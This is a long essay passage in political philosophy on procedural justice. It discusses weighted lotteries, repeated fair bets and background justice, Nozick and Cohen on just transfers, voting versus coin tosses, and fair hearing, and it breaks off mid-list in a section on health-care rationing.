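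A harder case for Stone is an official who picks Maya for no reason at all. No bad reason has affected the choice, yet Joe may feel that he should have had a chance. Stone could reply that nobody, including the official, can be confident that she had no reason, so it is better to toss a coin where others can see it. That is a good argument for public lotteries, but I suspect most people would still want the coin even if we could be certain that the official had no reason. Broome explains why better than Stone does.

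### Unequal claims

Broome also recommends lotteries when claims are slightly unequal. If Maya's claim is a little stronger than Joe's, he would give her a 51 per cent chance and Joe 49, because it seems implausible that so small a difference should leave Joe with no chance.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that this can't be right when the difference is large. In an example that Piller quotes, one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would give the medicine to the second person about one time in a thousand. Hooker sees no reason to take that risk, and thinks it completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim. According to Piller, Stone also believes that the good should go to whoever has the stronger claim.

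Piller replies that the size of the benefit distorts our judgement of this example. He instead imagines two colleagues who finish a job early, so one can go home. If one did nine hours of work and the other did one, a weighted lottery would give the one who did less a one-in-ten chance of going home, which seems unfair. If they did almost equal work, a weighted lottery seems a good way to decide. Piller thinks Broome's theory can accommodate both judgements. A weighted lottery is fair in giving each person a chance that matches the strength of their claim, but the result may be unfair if the weaker claim wins. As the weaker claim gets weaker, denying it any chance becomes less unfair and letting it win becomes more unfair. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only when claims are of similar strength.

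This seems right, but people must still judge where similarity ends. They may also be unable to say how strong the claims are. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object to Broome that it is almost impossible to calculate the correct weights, and that a lottery with incorrect weights is unfair. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that their objection does not damage Broome's account of fairness. Piller suggests that there may be no precise answer to how much worse it is to lose an arm than a finger. He would give the stronger claim a chance between about 75 and 98 per cent, and mentions that one could pick a figure from that range at random and then hold the lottery. If every figure were equally likely, this would amount to giving the arm an 86.5 per cent chance.

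A weighted lottery is not pure procedural justice, because there is a reason independent of the draw to prefer one possible winner over the other.

### How a long series of fair bets ends

Unlike the hospital's single coin toss, Rawls's card game involves repeated bets. Suppose Anna and Carl start with 100 units each and bet one unit at a time on a fair coin until one of them has everything. Let *N* be the total number of units and *i* the number Anna holds.

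Anna's chance of ending with everything is *i*/*N*. Each bet has an expected gain of zero, so her expected holding stays at *i* however long they play. At the end she has *N* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so *pN* = *i*, and *p* = *i*/*N*.

The average number of bets they will make is *i*(*N* − *i*). To see why, let *D*(*i*) be the average number still to come when Anna holds *i*. The next bet takes her to *i* − 1 or *i* + 1 with equal chances, so

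*D*(*i*) = 1 + ½*D*(*i* − 1) + ½*D*(*i* + 1).

No bets remain when she has nothing or everything, so *D*(0) = *D*(*N*) = 0. The only solution is *D*(*i*) = *i*(*N* − *i*).

| Anna's and Carl's holdings | Anna's chance of ending with everything | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1/2 | 10,000 |
| 150 and 50 | 3/4 | 7,500 |
| 180 and 20 | 9/10 | 3,600 |
| 199 and 1 | 199/200 | 199 |

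The gap between the players tends to grow over a long evening. After 2,500 bets, there is about one chance in three that one of them has at least 150. A player with 150 is a 3 to 1 favourite to win everything, although every bet is still even. If they play for long enough, one of them is practically certain to end with nothing.

The 3 to 1 odds don't make the game unfair by Rawls's definition, because Carl's expected gain is zero. He is in effect risking his 50 for a one-in-four chance of gaining 150 (¼ × 150 − ¾ × 50 = 0). But suppose they had 100 each until Anna stole 50 from Carl, and then they began to bet. Anna's expected holding would stay at 150 however long they played. Because fair bets don't correct an unfair start, the argument needs a separate premise about background conditions.

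### Background justice and periodic adjustment

The calculation also shows how a fair start can lead to an unfair start for people who come later. If 1,000 people with 100 each play until one of them has all 100,000, the other 999 may have no complaint, provided they knew what they were agreeing to. But the players' children didn't agree to anything, and most of them will begin with nothing.

Rawls thinks an economy has a similar problem. Even when each transaction is fair, many transactions over the years can together erode the conditions that made them fair. Oba divides Rawls's solution into three parts: rules that govern transactions directly, institutions (such as good public education) that secure fair background conditions, and periodic adjustments that restore those conditions as they erode. Rawls compares the adjustments to the draft in professional sports, in which teams recruit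 new players in reverse order of their ranking in the previous season. Without the draft, the gap between strong and weak teams would tend to grow, even if nobody cheated.

Anna and Carl could adopt a similar rule. After every hundred bets, the one with more than 100 gives half of the excess to the other, so if Anna has 120, she gives Carl 10. However long they play, their holdings will typically be about 12 away from 100 just before an adjustment. Without the rule, the typical distance would be 10 after a hundred bets and about 50 after 2,500. Since they start level and the rule applies to both, each still has an expected gain of zero from the game as a whole.

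Oba argues that such adjustments aim at institutions that work as they should, which may be compatible with many different distributions, and so do not impose a standard for how much each person should have. In a rigid class society, where family wealth largely determines people's prospects, fair opportunity might require fully equal wealth, whereas a less stratified society could tolerate more inequality. This does differ from aiming at a particular distribution, but somebody still has to judge when inequality has begun to undermine fair opportunity, and that judgement can be mistaken. Rawls's scheme therefore leaves outcomes to the procedure only within an allowed range.

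Real economies also differ from a betting game because trade usually benefits both sides, and people can become richer without anyone else becoming poorer. The calculation shows that extreme inequality can arise without wrongdoing. It doesn't show that such inequality must arise, or that it is unjust when it does.

### Nozick's just steps

Nozick rejects periodic adjustment. He holds that "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just" (quoted in *Just Transfer*, a 2005 blog post). On this view, if Anna and Carl started justly and bet honestly, Anna's 200 is hers, and taking any of it would be a new injustice.

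Nozick's best-known argument concerns the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. It starts with any distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, so he gains $250,000. The fans paid willingly from money that was justly theirs, so it is hard to see how the new distribution could be unjust. According to Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, Nozick thinks that people who are free to spend their money will break any pattern of distribution, and concludes that patterned principles of justice are incompatible with liberty.

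Further notes from Pomona College object that most patterns would not obviously stop anyone from paying to watch basketball, and that only a very strict egalitarianism would. Rawls's adjustments, for example, could let the fans pay and then tax Chamberlain's income. Nozick would object to the tax as well. In a later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he says that a society should coercively demand no more than respect for people's negative rights (roughly, rights against interference).

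Eric Mack, defending Nozick, argues that supporters of a pattern can't explain how innocuous actions could lead to an injustice. Barnes (2016), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux?*, replies that this ignores the harmful consequences a distribution may have. The betting game supports Barnes, since every bet may be innocuous even though the players' children suffer from the result. Mack also argues that constant redistribution prevents people from forming legitimate expectations about what they will own. Barnes thinks the requirement that people be able to form such expectations is either too demanding to be plausible or too weak to count against patterns. Anna and Carl, for example, could plan around a rule they had both known from the start. Barnes concludes that the Chamberlain argument can be defended only with empirical claims, which need evidence.

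### Cohen's diamond

The philosopher G. A. Cohen directly attacks the principle about just steps. In a passage from *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* that *Just Transfer* discusses, he imagines someone cheaply selling a diamond that both seller and buyer believe is glass. The buyer later discovers what it is worth and keeps it. The seller owned the diamond justly, and nobody used force or fraud in the sale, but few people would think the result entirely just. The post adds a case in which two people are comparing stones and accidentally go home with each other's.

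A reader of the post replies that no injustice occurs until the buyer makes the discovery and keeps quiet about it. This might work for the sale, but not for the mix-up, where the wrong person has the diamond from the moment the owners part, even if neither ever notices. Nozick could say that no just step took place in the mix-up, because the owner never transferred the diamond. For the sale, he could say that anyone who sells a stone without having it valued takes a risk, much as a gambler does. That is more convincing if the seller had some reason to think the stone might be valuable.

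Nozick could also revise his principle to cover only steps free of accident and error. *Just Transfer* argues that this would make the principle true but politically useless, because ignorance and accidents are common in real markets. That is slightly overstated, since a state could correct serious mistakes and leave other holdings alone. But it would need a way to find the mistakes and decide which were serious, so it could no longer treat the absence of force and fraud as sufficient.

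Cohen also denies that private property simply protects freedom. Freiman, who argues against him in *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, explains that Cohen thinks property involves coercive interference with everyone who doesn't own it. For example, someone who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket will be forced to leave. The interference may be justified, but it means that Nozick can't reject taxes merely because they restrict freedom. He has to show that the owner's freedom matters more than the freedom of the person without a ticket.

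### When a lottery would be unfair

Suppose either Peter or his cousin Sam broke into the house, and the evidence against them is equal. A court that tossed a coin to decide whom to convict would give them equal chances and keep out any prejudice against either. It would still be grossly unfair, because only one of them did it. Ruth and Daniel could reasonably toss for the ring when they had run out of evidence, since one of them had to have it. The court doesn't have to convict anyone, and it should acquit both Peter and Sam because each has only a 0.5 probability of being guilty.

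Weighting the lottery doesn't help. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 0.7 probability of guilt, and that the error ratio is 10. Acquitting them all has an expected loss of 70, and convicting them all has an expected loss of 300. Giving each a 70 per cent chance of conviction has an expected loss of 231 (0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 70). A lottery's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of its possible outcomes, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

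Imposing burdens by lot can still be fair. If an army must conscript 100 of 1,000 equally fit men, drawing names may be the fairest method, because somebody has to go and nobody is more liable than anyone else.

Piller discusses a lecturer who secretly marks essays by rolling dice. Every student has the same claim to proper marking and the same chance of a good mark, so on Broome's comparative account the lecturer is perfectly fair. Piller accepts this but says the lecturer is unjust, because he owes each student a proper assessment. Other people would just call him unfair. Either way, he has no excuse for using dice, because he could have read all the essays, whereas the hospital couldn't give one kidney to two patients.

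## The objection that no procedure is fair without an outcome standard

The argument for accepting the result of a fair lottery assumes that the procedure treats the parties fairly. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can show this without relying on a standard for outcomes. If they are right, the supposedly pure cases are not pure at all. We can set out their argument in three steps:

1. To call a procedure fair, we need a reason to prefer it to other procedures.
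2. Every such reason appeals either to the outcomes the procedure tends to produce or to rights that limit which outcomes are acceptable.
3. Therefore no procedure is fair independently of a standard for outcomes.

The first premise is hard to deny. If a hospital could decide which of two patients gets a kidney either by tossing a coin or by choosing the taller one, someone who calls the coin toss fairer should be able to say why. The political theorist Michael Walzer wrote that "no procedural arrangement can be defended except by some substantive argument" (quoted in Ehrenberg 2003, *Procedural Justice and Information in Conflict-Resolving Institutions*).

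Walzer's remark sounds like the second premise, but "substantive" is ambiguous. Ehrenberg points out that principles about procedures have their own substance, so he calls the justice of results "outcome justice". His example is the presumption of innocence, which has a good deal of moral content but concerns how a court should conduct a trial. Walzer is right if he means that a defence of a procedure must have some moral content. The second premise is stronger, since it requires that this content always concern outcomes.

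### A fair coin and a biased one

Suppose the hospital can toss either a fair coin or one that everyone knows lands heads seven times in ten, and that Maya gets the kidney on heads and Joe gets it on tails. Both results are possible with either coin, and neither would be wrong. A standard for who should get the kidney therefore can't explain why the fair coin is fairer.

A sceptic could instead suggest that we prefer the fair coin because, over many tosses, it tends to share kidneys evenly between heads and tails. Over 100 pairs of patients, the fair coin would give about 50 kidneys to patients with heads, and the biased coin about 70. But the patients with heads have nothing else in common, so it is hard to see why they should get half of the kidneys. If an even split were the aim, a rota that gave the kidney to heads in odd-numbered cases and to tails in even-numbered ones would do better.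 It would split the kidneys exactly 50–50, whereas 100 fair tosses have about a 6 per cent chance of a split at least as uneven as 60–40. Yet under the rota, a patient with tails in an odd-numbered case would have no chance. We would also prefer the fair coin if the hospital were going to toss it only once.

Equal chance is therefore a standard for how the hospital treats Maya and Joe before the toss, and it leaves open which of them should get the kidney. The sceptic can reply that the hospital also distributes chances, so an equal distribution of chances is itself an outcome. We can use "outcome" that way, but the sceptic's conclusion is then compatible with pure procedural justice, which requires only that no independent standard determines who should win. A standard of equal chances doesn't determine that.

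### Entitlements and unacceptable results

The second premise also mentions rights. In "The Very Idea of Pure Procedural Justice" (1980), William Nelson claimed that Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice can be understood entirely in terms of entitlement. According to Meshelski, in *Procedural Justice and Affirmative Action*, Nelson was unusual in noticing how new Rawls's idea was. Rawls cites the political philosopher Brian Barry as if they agreed, but for Barry procedural fairness meant only following a procedure's formalities, and he treated fair background conditions separately.

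This works well for card players. If Carl loses 10 to Anna, the money becomes hers because it was his and he freely staked it. His right to the money existed before the game, so the game alone doesn't make the result just. But such rights determine only who may stake what, not who should win, so they don't provide an independent standard for the final holdings.

Entitlement explains less in the kidney case, because the kidney belonged to neither patient. The hospital's promise to abide by the toss may entitle the winner to the kidney, but the same promise would seem to create the same entitlement if the coin were biased. That entitlement may explain why the result should stand, but not why a fair coin is fairer than a biased one.

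Meshelski rejects Nelson's claim. She argues that in pure procedural justice we judge the procedure and the outcome together, so an injustice in either makes the other unjust as well. Cheating makes the result of a game unjust, and a harmful result can make the game itself unjust, as in Russian roulette. Suppose six people freely agree to play with one bullet, nobody cheats, and each has a one-in-six chance of being shot. On her view the game is still unjust, because someone dies for sport.

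If that makes the game unjust, there is an independent standard, because we can say without mentioning the rules of the game that nobody should die for sport. This standard rules out the whole game, but it gives no reason to prefer one player's death to another's, and it doesn't apply to a toss for a clock. Russian roulette therefore shows that we need to limit the outcomes we leave to a procedure, as in quasi-pure procedural justice, but not that we need a standard for choosing within those limits.

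Meshelski applies her account to hiring. Robert Taylor argues that Rawls can't permit racial quotas, because nobody knows who would have got which job under a fair procedure. Meshelski replies that Rawls's idea of procedural justice doesn't forbid interfering with the results. Her reply is convincing if the employer announces the quota in advance, because the quota is then part of the procedure, and we can ask whether that procedure is fair. It is less convincing if the employer promises a candidate the job and then rejects her, because that changes the procedure after the result is known, as a surgeon would by asking for best of three after losing a coin toss.

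### Being heard and winning

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that people in a modern democracy would always disagree about how to live, and therefore about which distributions are just. But he thought they could agree on fair procedures for settling their disputes. On this view, people can reasonably insist on being heard, but not on winning. In *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, Cohen (1994) replies that agreement on procedures already depends on some agreement about outcomes.

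He imagines a society with several religions, in which everyone accepts democracy and has full political rights. The majority then passes a constitutional amendment that requires everyone to worship on Sunday. Its opponents can still vote and campaign for repeal. But people who believe that God requires them to worship on another day could hardly have agreed to a procedure that might produce this result. They are more likely to accept a democratic constitution if it prevents the majority from restricting freedom of worship.

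A defender of Hampshire could say that a religiously divided society needs a different procedure, such as one requiring a larger majority. Cohen answers that this "gives away the game". He defines a procedural value as one that people use to assess procedures without regard to their results. If requiring a larger majority is fairer because it protects freedom of worship, the reason for preferring it isn't procedural in this sense.

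Cohen also points out that Hampshire himself considers five practices unjust in every society: slavery, absolute monarchy, unregulated factory labour, denying women fair opportunities, and the unlimited accumulation of vast fortunes. A majority could vote for any of these. To rule them out, Hampshire must require more of a fair procedure, for example that people offer reasons others could accept. Cohen adds that anyone who accepts democracy because it treats citizens as equals can't argue, within the democratic process, that some people's interests count for less.

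Finally, Cohen suggests that people are entitled to insist on being heard because they have an interest in expressing their convictions and in being publicly recognized as equals, and that both interests extend beyond politics. Someone with a compelling reason to speak about taxes may have an equally compelling reason to preach. Cohen thinks that equal recognition also supports equal opportunity and even Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible.

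The example of Sunday worship is the best of these arguments. It shows that people with deep commitments have reason to want limits on what a vote can decide. But a vote may still settle the choice among the outcomes within those limits. The step to the difference principle is much weaker, because someone can believe that everyone deserves an equal say and still think that high earners should keep most of what they earn.

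Cohen argues only that if people can agree on procedures despite their moral disagreements, they can also agree on substance. He acknowledges that a nihilist could accept this and conclude that people can't agree on either. That doesn't help Hampshire, who was confident that they could agree on procedures.

### A coin toss between two laws

Suppose a village of 100 people must decide whether to close its main street to cars, and 80 want to close it. If voting is valuable only because it is fair, the village could toss a coin instead. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund says of a coin toss between two options that "nothing could be fairer". But he assumes that choosing laws this way would give citizens no strong moral reason to obey them. He concludes that the procedural fairness of voting can't give laws much legitimacy either.

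Defenders of voting could say that it lets everyone argue their case before the decision is made. Estlund replies that the villagers could hold the same debate and then choose at random among all the options that anyone still supported. If a single villager wanted to close the street only on Sundays, that option would have the same chance as the two popular ones. In one respect this looks fairer than a vote, because no view suffers from having few supporters. If defenders say instead that debate helps people recognise the better reasons, they rely on an independent standard for which reasons are better.

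A simpler reply is that voting, unlike a coin toss, tends to select what most people think best. That is true, but equal treatment alone doesn't explain why the number of supporters should matter. The village could draw one ballot at random and adopt the option marked on it, a procedure Estlund calls "Queen for a Day". Each villager would then have an equal chance of deciding, and popular options would be more likely to win.

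| Procedure | Chance that the street closes | Average number of villagers who don't get their way |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50 |
| Draw one ballot | 80% | 32 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 20 |

All three procedures treat the villagers alike. Majority voting disappoints the fewest people. That is a good reason to use it, but it concerns outcomes. If the same 20 people lose every vote, drawing a ballot at random may even be fairer, since they would then win about one decision in five.

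Estlund thinks a coin toss is inadequate because it has no tendency to reach correct decisions. On his view, a democratic procedure makes laws legitimate if it is fair, does better than chance at finding the right answer, and is the best such procedure that one can defend in terms acceptable to all reasonable citizens. A law can therefore be legitimate even if it is mistaken. The acceptability condition is meant to prevent rule by experts, because reasonable citizens may refuse to hand over their moral judgement to anyone. Estlund admits that theories based on an equal role for participants have an advantage, since they needn't claim that democracy makes good decisions.

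His challenge succeeds against the view that fairness alone explains the value of voting, but it doesn't establish his own explanation. Suppose villagers are choosing a colour for the village hall, and 80 want green and 20 want blue. Neither colour is correct, but a coin toss still seems a poor way to decide because it ignores what people want.

Even that may not be the whole explanation. If a perfectly accurate poll showed that 80 villagers wanted green, and the mayor had the hall painted green without a vote, most people would get the colour they wanted, but the villagers could still complain that nobody had let them decide. Their complaint fits Waldron's view that majority decision respects people by giving each person's view equal weight. A coin toss also treats their views equally, because it gives no weight to any of them. Waldron's defence therefore needs the further premise that people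 are owed a say. This is a substantive moral claim, but it doesn't tell us which law or colour to choose.

### Which procedure should choose the procedure?

Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether the cousins or the vicar should decide, and their dispute could lead to a regress. If they need another fair procedure to choose each procedure, they can never begin.

One answer is to test whether a procedure would choose itself, but unfair procedures can pass this test. A club might hold a majority vote on whether to decide things by majority vote, but a chairman with the right to choose the procedure can likewise choose rule by the chairman. In a country where only men can vote, a majority of them may vote to keep it that way. A fair procedure can also fail the test, because a majority might sensibly decide that important questions require two-thirds of the votes.

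Choosing a procedure by lot does not help unless the list of procedures is fair. Suppose the hospital draws lots to decide between a fair coin and one that gives Maya a 70 per cent chance. Her overall chance is then 60 per cent (½ × 50 + ½ × 70). Adding a third coin that gives Joe a 70 per cent chance would restore equality, but someone would first have to notice that the list favours Maya.

Agreement is more useful in practice. If Ruth and Daniel had accepted the cousins before either knew what the cousins thought about need and past care, that would end the dispute without another procedure. But if Ruth agreed only because she couldn't afford to wait for her share, her agreement would do little to show that the procedure was fair. Ruth and Daniel would have to give a reason why such pressure matters.

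The regress can end with a reason for using a procedure, as it does in Waldron's appeal to equal respect. Someone can always ask for a further reason, but the same is true of outcome standards. A person who thinks that shares should depend on need can't prove it by a vote, and will also have to stop giving reasons at some point. The regress shows that we can't justify every procedure by another procedure, but not that the justification has to end with a standard for outcomes.

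### The original position as a test case

Rawls derives his principles of justice from a thought experiment called the original position. In it, people choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage. Rawls says his theory can use pure procedural justice "from the beginning", meaning that the principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions.

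But Rawls also tests the result against considered judgements, the moral convictions in which we have most confidence. If the original position led to a principle that permitted religious persecution, we could change how we described the original position. We could also give up a conviction that conflicted with an otherwise attractive principle. We go back and forth until our principles and convictions fit together, a state that Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. Critics suspect that this makes our convictions an independent standard. If we keep changing the procedure until we like the result, they object, we can't defend the result by saying that we followed the procedure.

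Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, compares Rawls's idea with an imagined "pure procedural truth", on which any result of correct scientific procedure would be valid by definition. But when a result is strange enough, scientists may suspect a mistake in the procedure, even if several laboratories have replicated the result. In the chapter *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Piper says that reflective equilibrium looks like perfect procedural justice if we choose the premises so that they lead to the convictions we already have. But Rawls allows that a person's sense of justice may change radically during the process, and Piper takes this to make it more like a pure procedure.

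That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A detective may change her mind about which witnesses to trust, but there is still a fact about who committed the burglary. Likewise, we are willing to revise our moral convictions, so they aren't a fixed standard, but they could still be imperfect evidence of one. Moral constructivists deny that any such standard exists before a suitable procedure of reasoning establishes it. Reflective equilibrium is compatible with either view, so Rawls's use of it doesn't show that his critics are right.

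A more serious difficulty is that a pure procedure must actually be carried out, and nobody has ever been in the original position. Rawls's defenders can reply that the original position is a way of reasoning that anyone can carry out now. But then it is more like a calculation than a card game. If two people start from the same premises and reach incompatible answers, at least one of them has made a mistake.

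Estlund explains that a standard can be independent of the procedure people actually use even if it refers to a hypothetical procedure. Principles that people would choose in the original position are therefore an independent standard for judging what a real parliament does. This fits Rawls's view that just laws must stay within limits set by principles.

The original position also depends on more than fairness. Cohen notes that Rawls gives the parties an interest in forming and revising their ideas of a good life, which helps to explain why they would choose freedom of conscience. It isn't clear that the procedure would be less fair without that interest. *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) uses the theories of Rawls and the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes to argue that social contract theories are either purely procedural but not just, or just but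 only derivatively procedural.

Rawls would do best to accept the second description. He can say that the original position expresses a moral view of people as free and equal, and that he must defend this view on its merits. The procedure alone then no longer justifies his principles. But he can still hold that, once institutions satisfy those principles, no further standard determines how much any particular person should have.

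Meshelski disagrees with Nelson and thinks Rawls is consistent. On her account, we always judge pure procedures and their outcomes together, which explains why Rawls may adjust the original position in light of its results. But most people who call a procedure pure would expect justification to run only from the procedure to its outcome, and it no longer does if an unwelcome principle is a reason to change the procedure.

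### Can a procedure define justice?

Newey (2012) argues that none of Rawls's three kinds gives a satisfactory account of procedural justice. He objects that imperfect procedural justice assumes there could be an authoritative source of justice apart from procedures, and that perfect procedural justice is "double-minded" about independent standards. Rawls's cake example illustrates the second objection. If equal slices are fair, it is puzzling to say that the cutting rule has its own kind of justice, since a baker who measured the slices would do just as well.

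Pure procedural justice avoids having two authorities, but it seems to make an outcome just merely because somebody decided on it. Newey adds that even if a political procedure fixed what the word "justice" applied to, it would have no authority over the word afterwards. Suppose a parliament defines a metre as the length of a certain metal bar. It can't then make a table a metre long by voting that it is. It could adopt a new definition, but that wouldn't change the table's length. Similarly, if an assembly settled what "just" meant, citizens could then use the word to criticise its next decision.

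This is a good argument against anyone who thinks a parliament's approval is enough to make a decision just. It is less damaging to the case for imperfect procedures, because people can accept a decision as final, like a ruling by Hart's scorer, and still criticise it by an independent standard.

The argument also doesn't count against the hospital's coin toss, which doesn't define justice. The toss only determines who gets the kidney, after the hospital has accepted the moral premise that Maya and Joe have equal claims. That premise can be false, and tossing the coin won't make it true. But if it is true, the sceptic still has to name a standard by which one of the two patients should have won.

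## What makes a procedure fair apart from its results

The hospital's coin is fair to Maya and Joe because it gives them equal chances. But most public decisions are not made by lottery, and people who call them fair usually mention other features, such as an impartial decision-maker, a hearing for everyone, rules set beforehand, similar treatment of similar cases, reasons given in public, and a chance for the loser to appeal.

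These six features often lead to better decisions. To find out whether they matter for any other reason, we need cases in which a fair procedure gives the wrong result or an unfair one gives the right result. Suppose a council has one empty flat, which should go to the household that needs it most.

| Feature | The council has it, but the wrong household gets the flat | The council lacks it, but the right household gets the flat |
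|---|---|---|
| Impartial decider | An officer who knows none of the applicants misreads a medical report | An officer gives the flat to her sister, who happens to need it most |
| Hearing all sides | A panel listens to everyone and falls for the best speaker | An officer refuses to see anyone but reads the files correctly |
| Rules fixed in advance | The published points scheme leaves out illness, which is the neediest household's main problem | The council adds points for illness after reading the applications |
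| Like treatment of like cases | The council ignores overcrowding for everyone, including the neediest household | The council counts overcrowding for one family and ignores it for another, but both would have lost anyway |
| Public reasons | The council openly explains that it prefers people born in the town | The council chooses well and refuses to say why |
| Appeal | An appeal panel overturns a correct decision | The first decision is final and correct |

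The council can have any of the six features and still choose the wrong household. The cases on the right are more useful because nobody there can complain that the flat went to the wrong people, so any remaining complaint must be about the procedure.

The other applicants seem to have a complaint against the officer who chose her sister. They had no claim to the flat, but they could expect an officer who would have given it to them if they had needed it more. A sceptic can say that this complaint is really about the risk of a bad result, because much of it disappears if everyone knows that the officer is scrupulous and would have turned her sister down if anyone else had been needier. The missing appeal is similar, since if the first decision was certain to be right, an appeal could only have made things worse.

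Other complaints pass this test. The family whose overcrowding the council ignored would have lost anyway, but the council still treated their problem as less important than the same problem next door. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher David Miller calls justice the opposite of arbitrariness and says it requires treating relevantly similar cases alike. He also thinks a rule about what people are due must be fairly stable. An applicant may have turned down a room elsewhere because the published scheme put her first. If the council then adds points for illness, she has a complaint even if the new scheme is better. The council could have avoided wronging her by starting the new scheme with the next flat.

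But consistency alone is not worth much. Societies that kept slaves had rules about treating slaves fairly, and an owner could follow those rules scrupulously while still keeping slaves. Treating like cases alike also requires deciding which similarities matter, as when the council has to decide whether being born in the town counts.

### Why people are owed a hearing

The applicants whom the officer refused to see may have the strongest complaint. If one of them wanted to explain why her family needed a home, it would be strange for the council to compensate her with something else she enjoys, such as cinema tickets. Solum mentions scholars who reduce procedural fairness to costs and benefits, and who might count a hearing as a benefit only because people have "a taste for participation". On that view, the tickets could make up for the refusal, and an applicant who doesn't care about being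 heard loses nothing when the officer turns her away.

The political philosopher Emanuela Ceva argues that procedures must respect the moral status of accusers, defendants and witnesses, whether or not this helps a court find the truth. She uses an example of Miller's, which Lal's review of her 2016 book *Interactive Justice* traces to the film *The Accused*, in which Jodie Foster plays a rape survivor. Such a woman might approve of her attackers' sentences and still feel wronged a second time because nobody had listened to her.

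The woman's feeling doesn't prove that the court wronged her. If the court did wrong her, it did so by settling something that happened to her as if it were other people's business. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), Miller names four virtues of a procedure: equality, accuracy, publicity and dignity. Accuracy mainly serves the result. The other three concern how officials treat people while deciding, and a hearing can serve all three.

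### Hampshire's principle

Stuart Hampshire thought that people could agree on fair procedures but not on just outcomes, and he made hearing both sides central to procedural justice. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1996), he attributes disagreement about outcomes to people's different memories, loyalties and imaginations, but he thinks that almost every culture values fairness in settling conflicts. Every society needs some way to judge between rival claims, some council to debate decisions such as whether to go to war, and some kind of inquiry after a defeat or an epidemic. All of these involve weighing opposing arguments, so they come under the maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side".

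Hampshire says that a just procedure must give each side a hearing, and that there must be an institution with recognised rules where the argument can take place. The detailed rules are accidents of history, and people can argue about those too.

Hampshire gives the example of a duel, which can be fair in a way that an ambush can't. The poet Alexander Pushkin died in a duel and the playwright Christopher Marlowe in a pub brawl, and Hampshire says people have always felt the difference. The duel is a clear case of a fair procedure with a bad result. Duellists don't have to listen to each other, so a duel's advantage in fairness over an ambush comes from giving both sides an equal opportunity. Hampshire calls the duel only a partial analogy for argument in a court or parliament.

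He also asks why people who believe in one true morality should listen to opponents they consider wicked. He answers that everyone weighs pros and cons in their own mind, whatever they are trying to achieve. He thinks we learned to do this as children, by imitating the arguments we heard around us. Someone who refuses to hear the other side in public therefore rejects a method they use in private every day.

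Weighing reasons for and against an action is not enough to support Hampshire's principle of hearing the other side, because a person can do it without giving opponents a say. A burglar planning a break-in would be wise to consider what the householder might do, but that gives him no reason to ask for her opinion. A fanatic can likewise study his opponents' arguments carefully in order to defeat them, and still forbid them to speak. *Just interactions in value conflicts* (Ceva, 2011) also concludes that Hampshire fails to give his principle a sound moral foundation.

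Hampshire accepted that people may override procedural justice in exceptional circumstances, for example to save lives or prevent widespread misery. He was a socialist who expected to lose many political fights, and he thought it would be unfair to frustrate a majority's properly reached decision unless the policy was overwhelmingly evil. But unlike Waldron, he saw no reason to think that the most popular policy ought to prevail. He valued democratic constitutions mainly because they protect minorities and make sure they get a hearing.

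### Ceva on equal say

Ceva instead starts from equality, arguing that each party to a conflict should have an equal chance to have a say and that all of them could be expected to endorse this. In her book she supports the idea with an "acceptability test", in which people imagine being a party to a deadlocked conflict over values and say what treatment they would find morally acceptable. Lal explains that Ceva intends the test for a wider group than the ideally reasonable people to whom Rawls wants to justify society's basic institutions. Ceva does exclude anarchists and people who profit from the conflict.

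These exclusions suggest that the test is not morally neutral. A zealot might say he would accept a procedure only if the truth, as he sees it, got a hearing. To answer him, Ceva has to rely on the moral claim that people are owed equal treatment even when they are mistaken.

One of Ceva's examples is the dispute over Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman in Florida. Her husband wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube, and her parents wanted them to leave it in. No compromise was possible, because the tube had to stay in or come out. Ceva accepts that hearing both sides may not resolve a conflict, but she thinks it can help people manage one justly by enabling them to treat it as a joint problem instead of trying to defeat each other. She recommends methods such as mediation and sustained dialogue, sometimes after an effort to calm the parties down. On her view, how people treat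 each other during a conflict is a matter of justice in its own right, alongside the justice of the outcome. However, someone still had to decide whether to remove the tube, and her principle doesn't specify who should make that decision.

Critics have also questioned whether everyone should get an equal hearing. Valentini (2018), in *Interactive justice, the boundary problem, and proportionality*, argues that Ceva pays too little attention to who counts as a party, and that considering this question casts doubt on an equal right to a hearing. Suppose a council wants to build a rubbish incinerator. The incinerator would affect both the family next door and a driver who passes the chimney once a year, but giving them equal time to speak would hardly be fair to the family.

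Ottonelli (2018), in *Interactive justice, pluralism and oppression*, worries that the principle treats oppressed minorities unfairly. A gay couple, for example, might object to discussing their marriage as a joint problem with people who want to dissolve it. Ceva could reply that the couple also gain a hearing, which they may never have had. They do, but they risk their marriage in the discussion, while their opponents risk nothing comparable. How much of a hearing people get should therefore depend partly on what they stand to lose, and some questions, such as freedom of worship in Cohen's example, should perhaps not be open at all.

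### Rationing health care

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a more practical account of fair procedure for bodies that decide which treatments to fund. People may agree that such a body should help the sickest patients and also do as much good as it can with its money. They still disagree about how much priority the sickest should have, or when small benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few. Since no agreed principle settles these questions, Daniels and Sabin ask for a fair process, which they call "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

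- Publicity: the public can find out which decisions limit care and why the body made them.
- Relevance: the reasons must reasonably explain how the body is trying to meet people's varied health needs with limited money. They should be considerations that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
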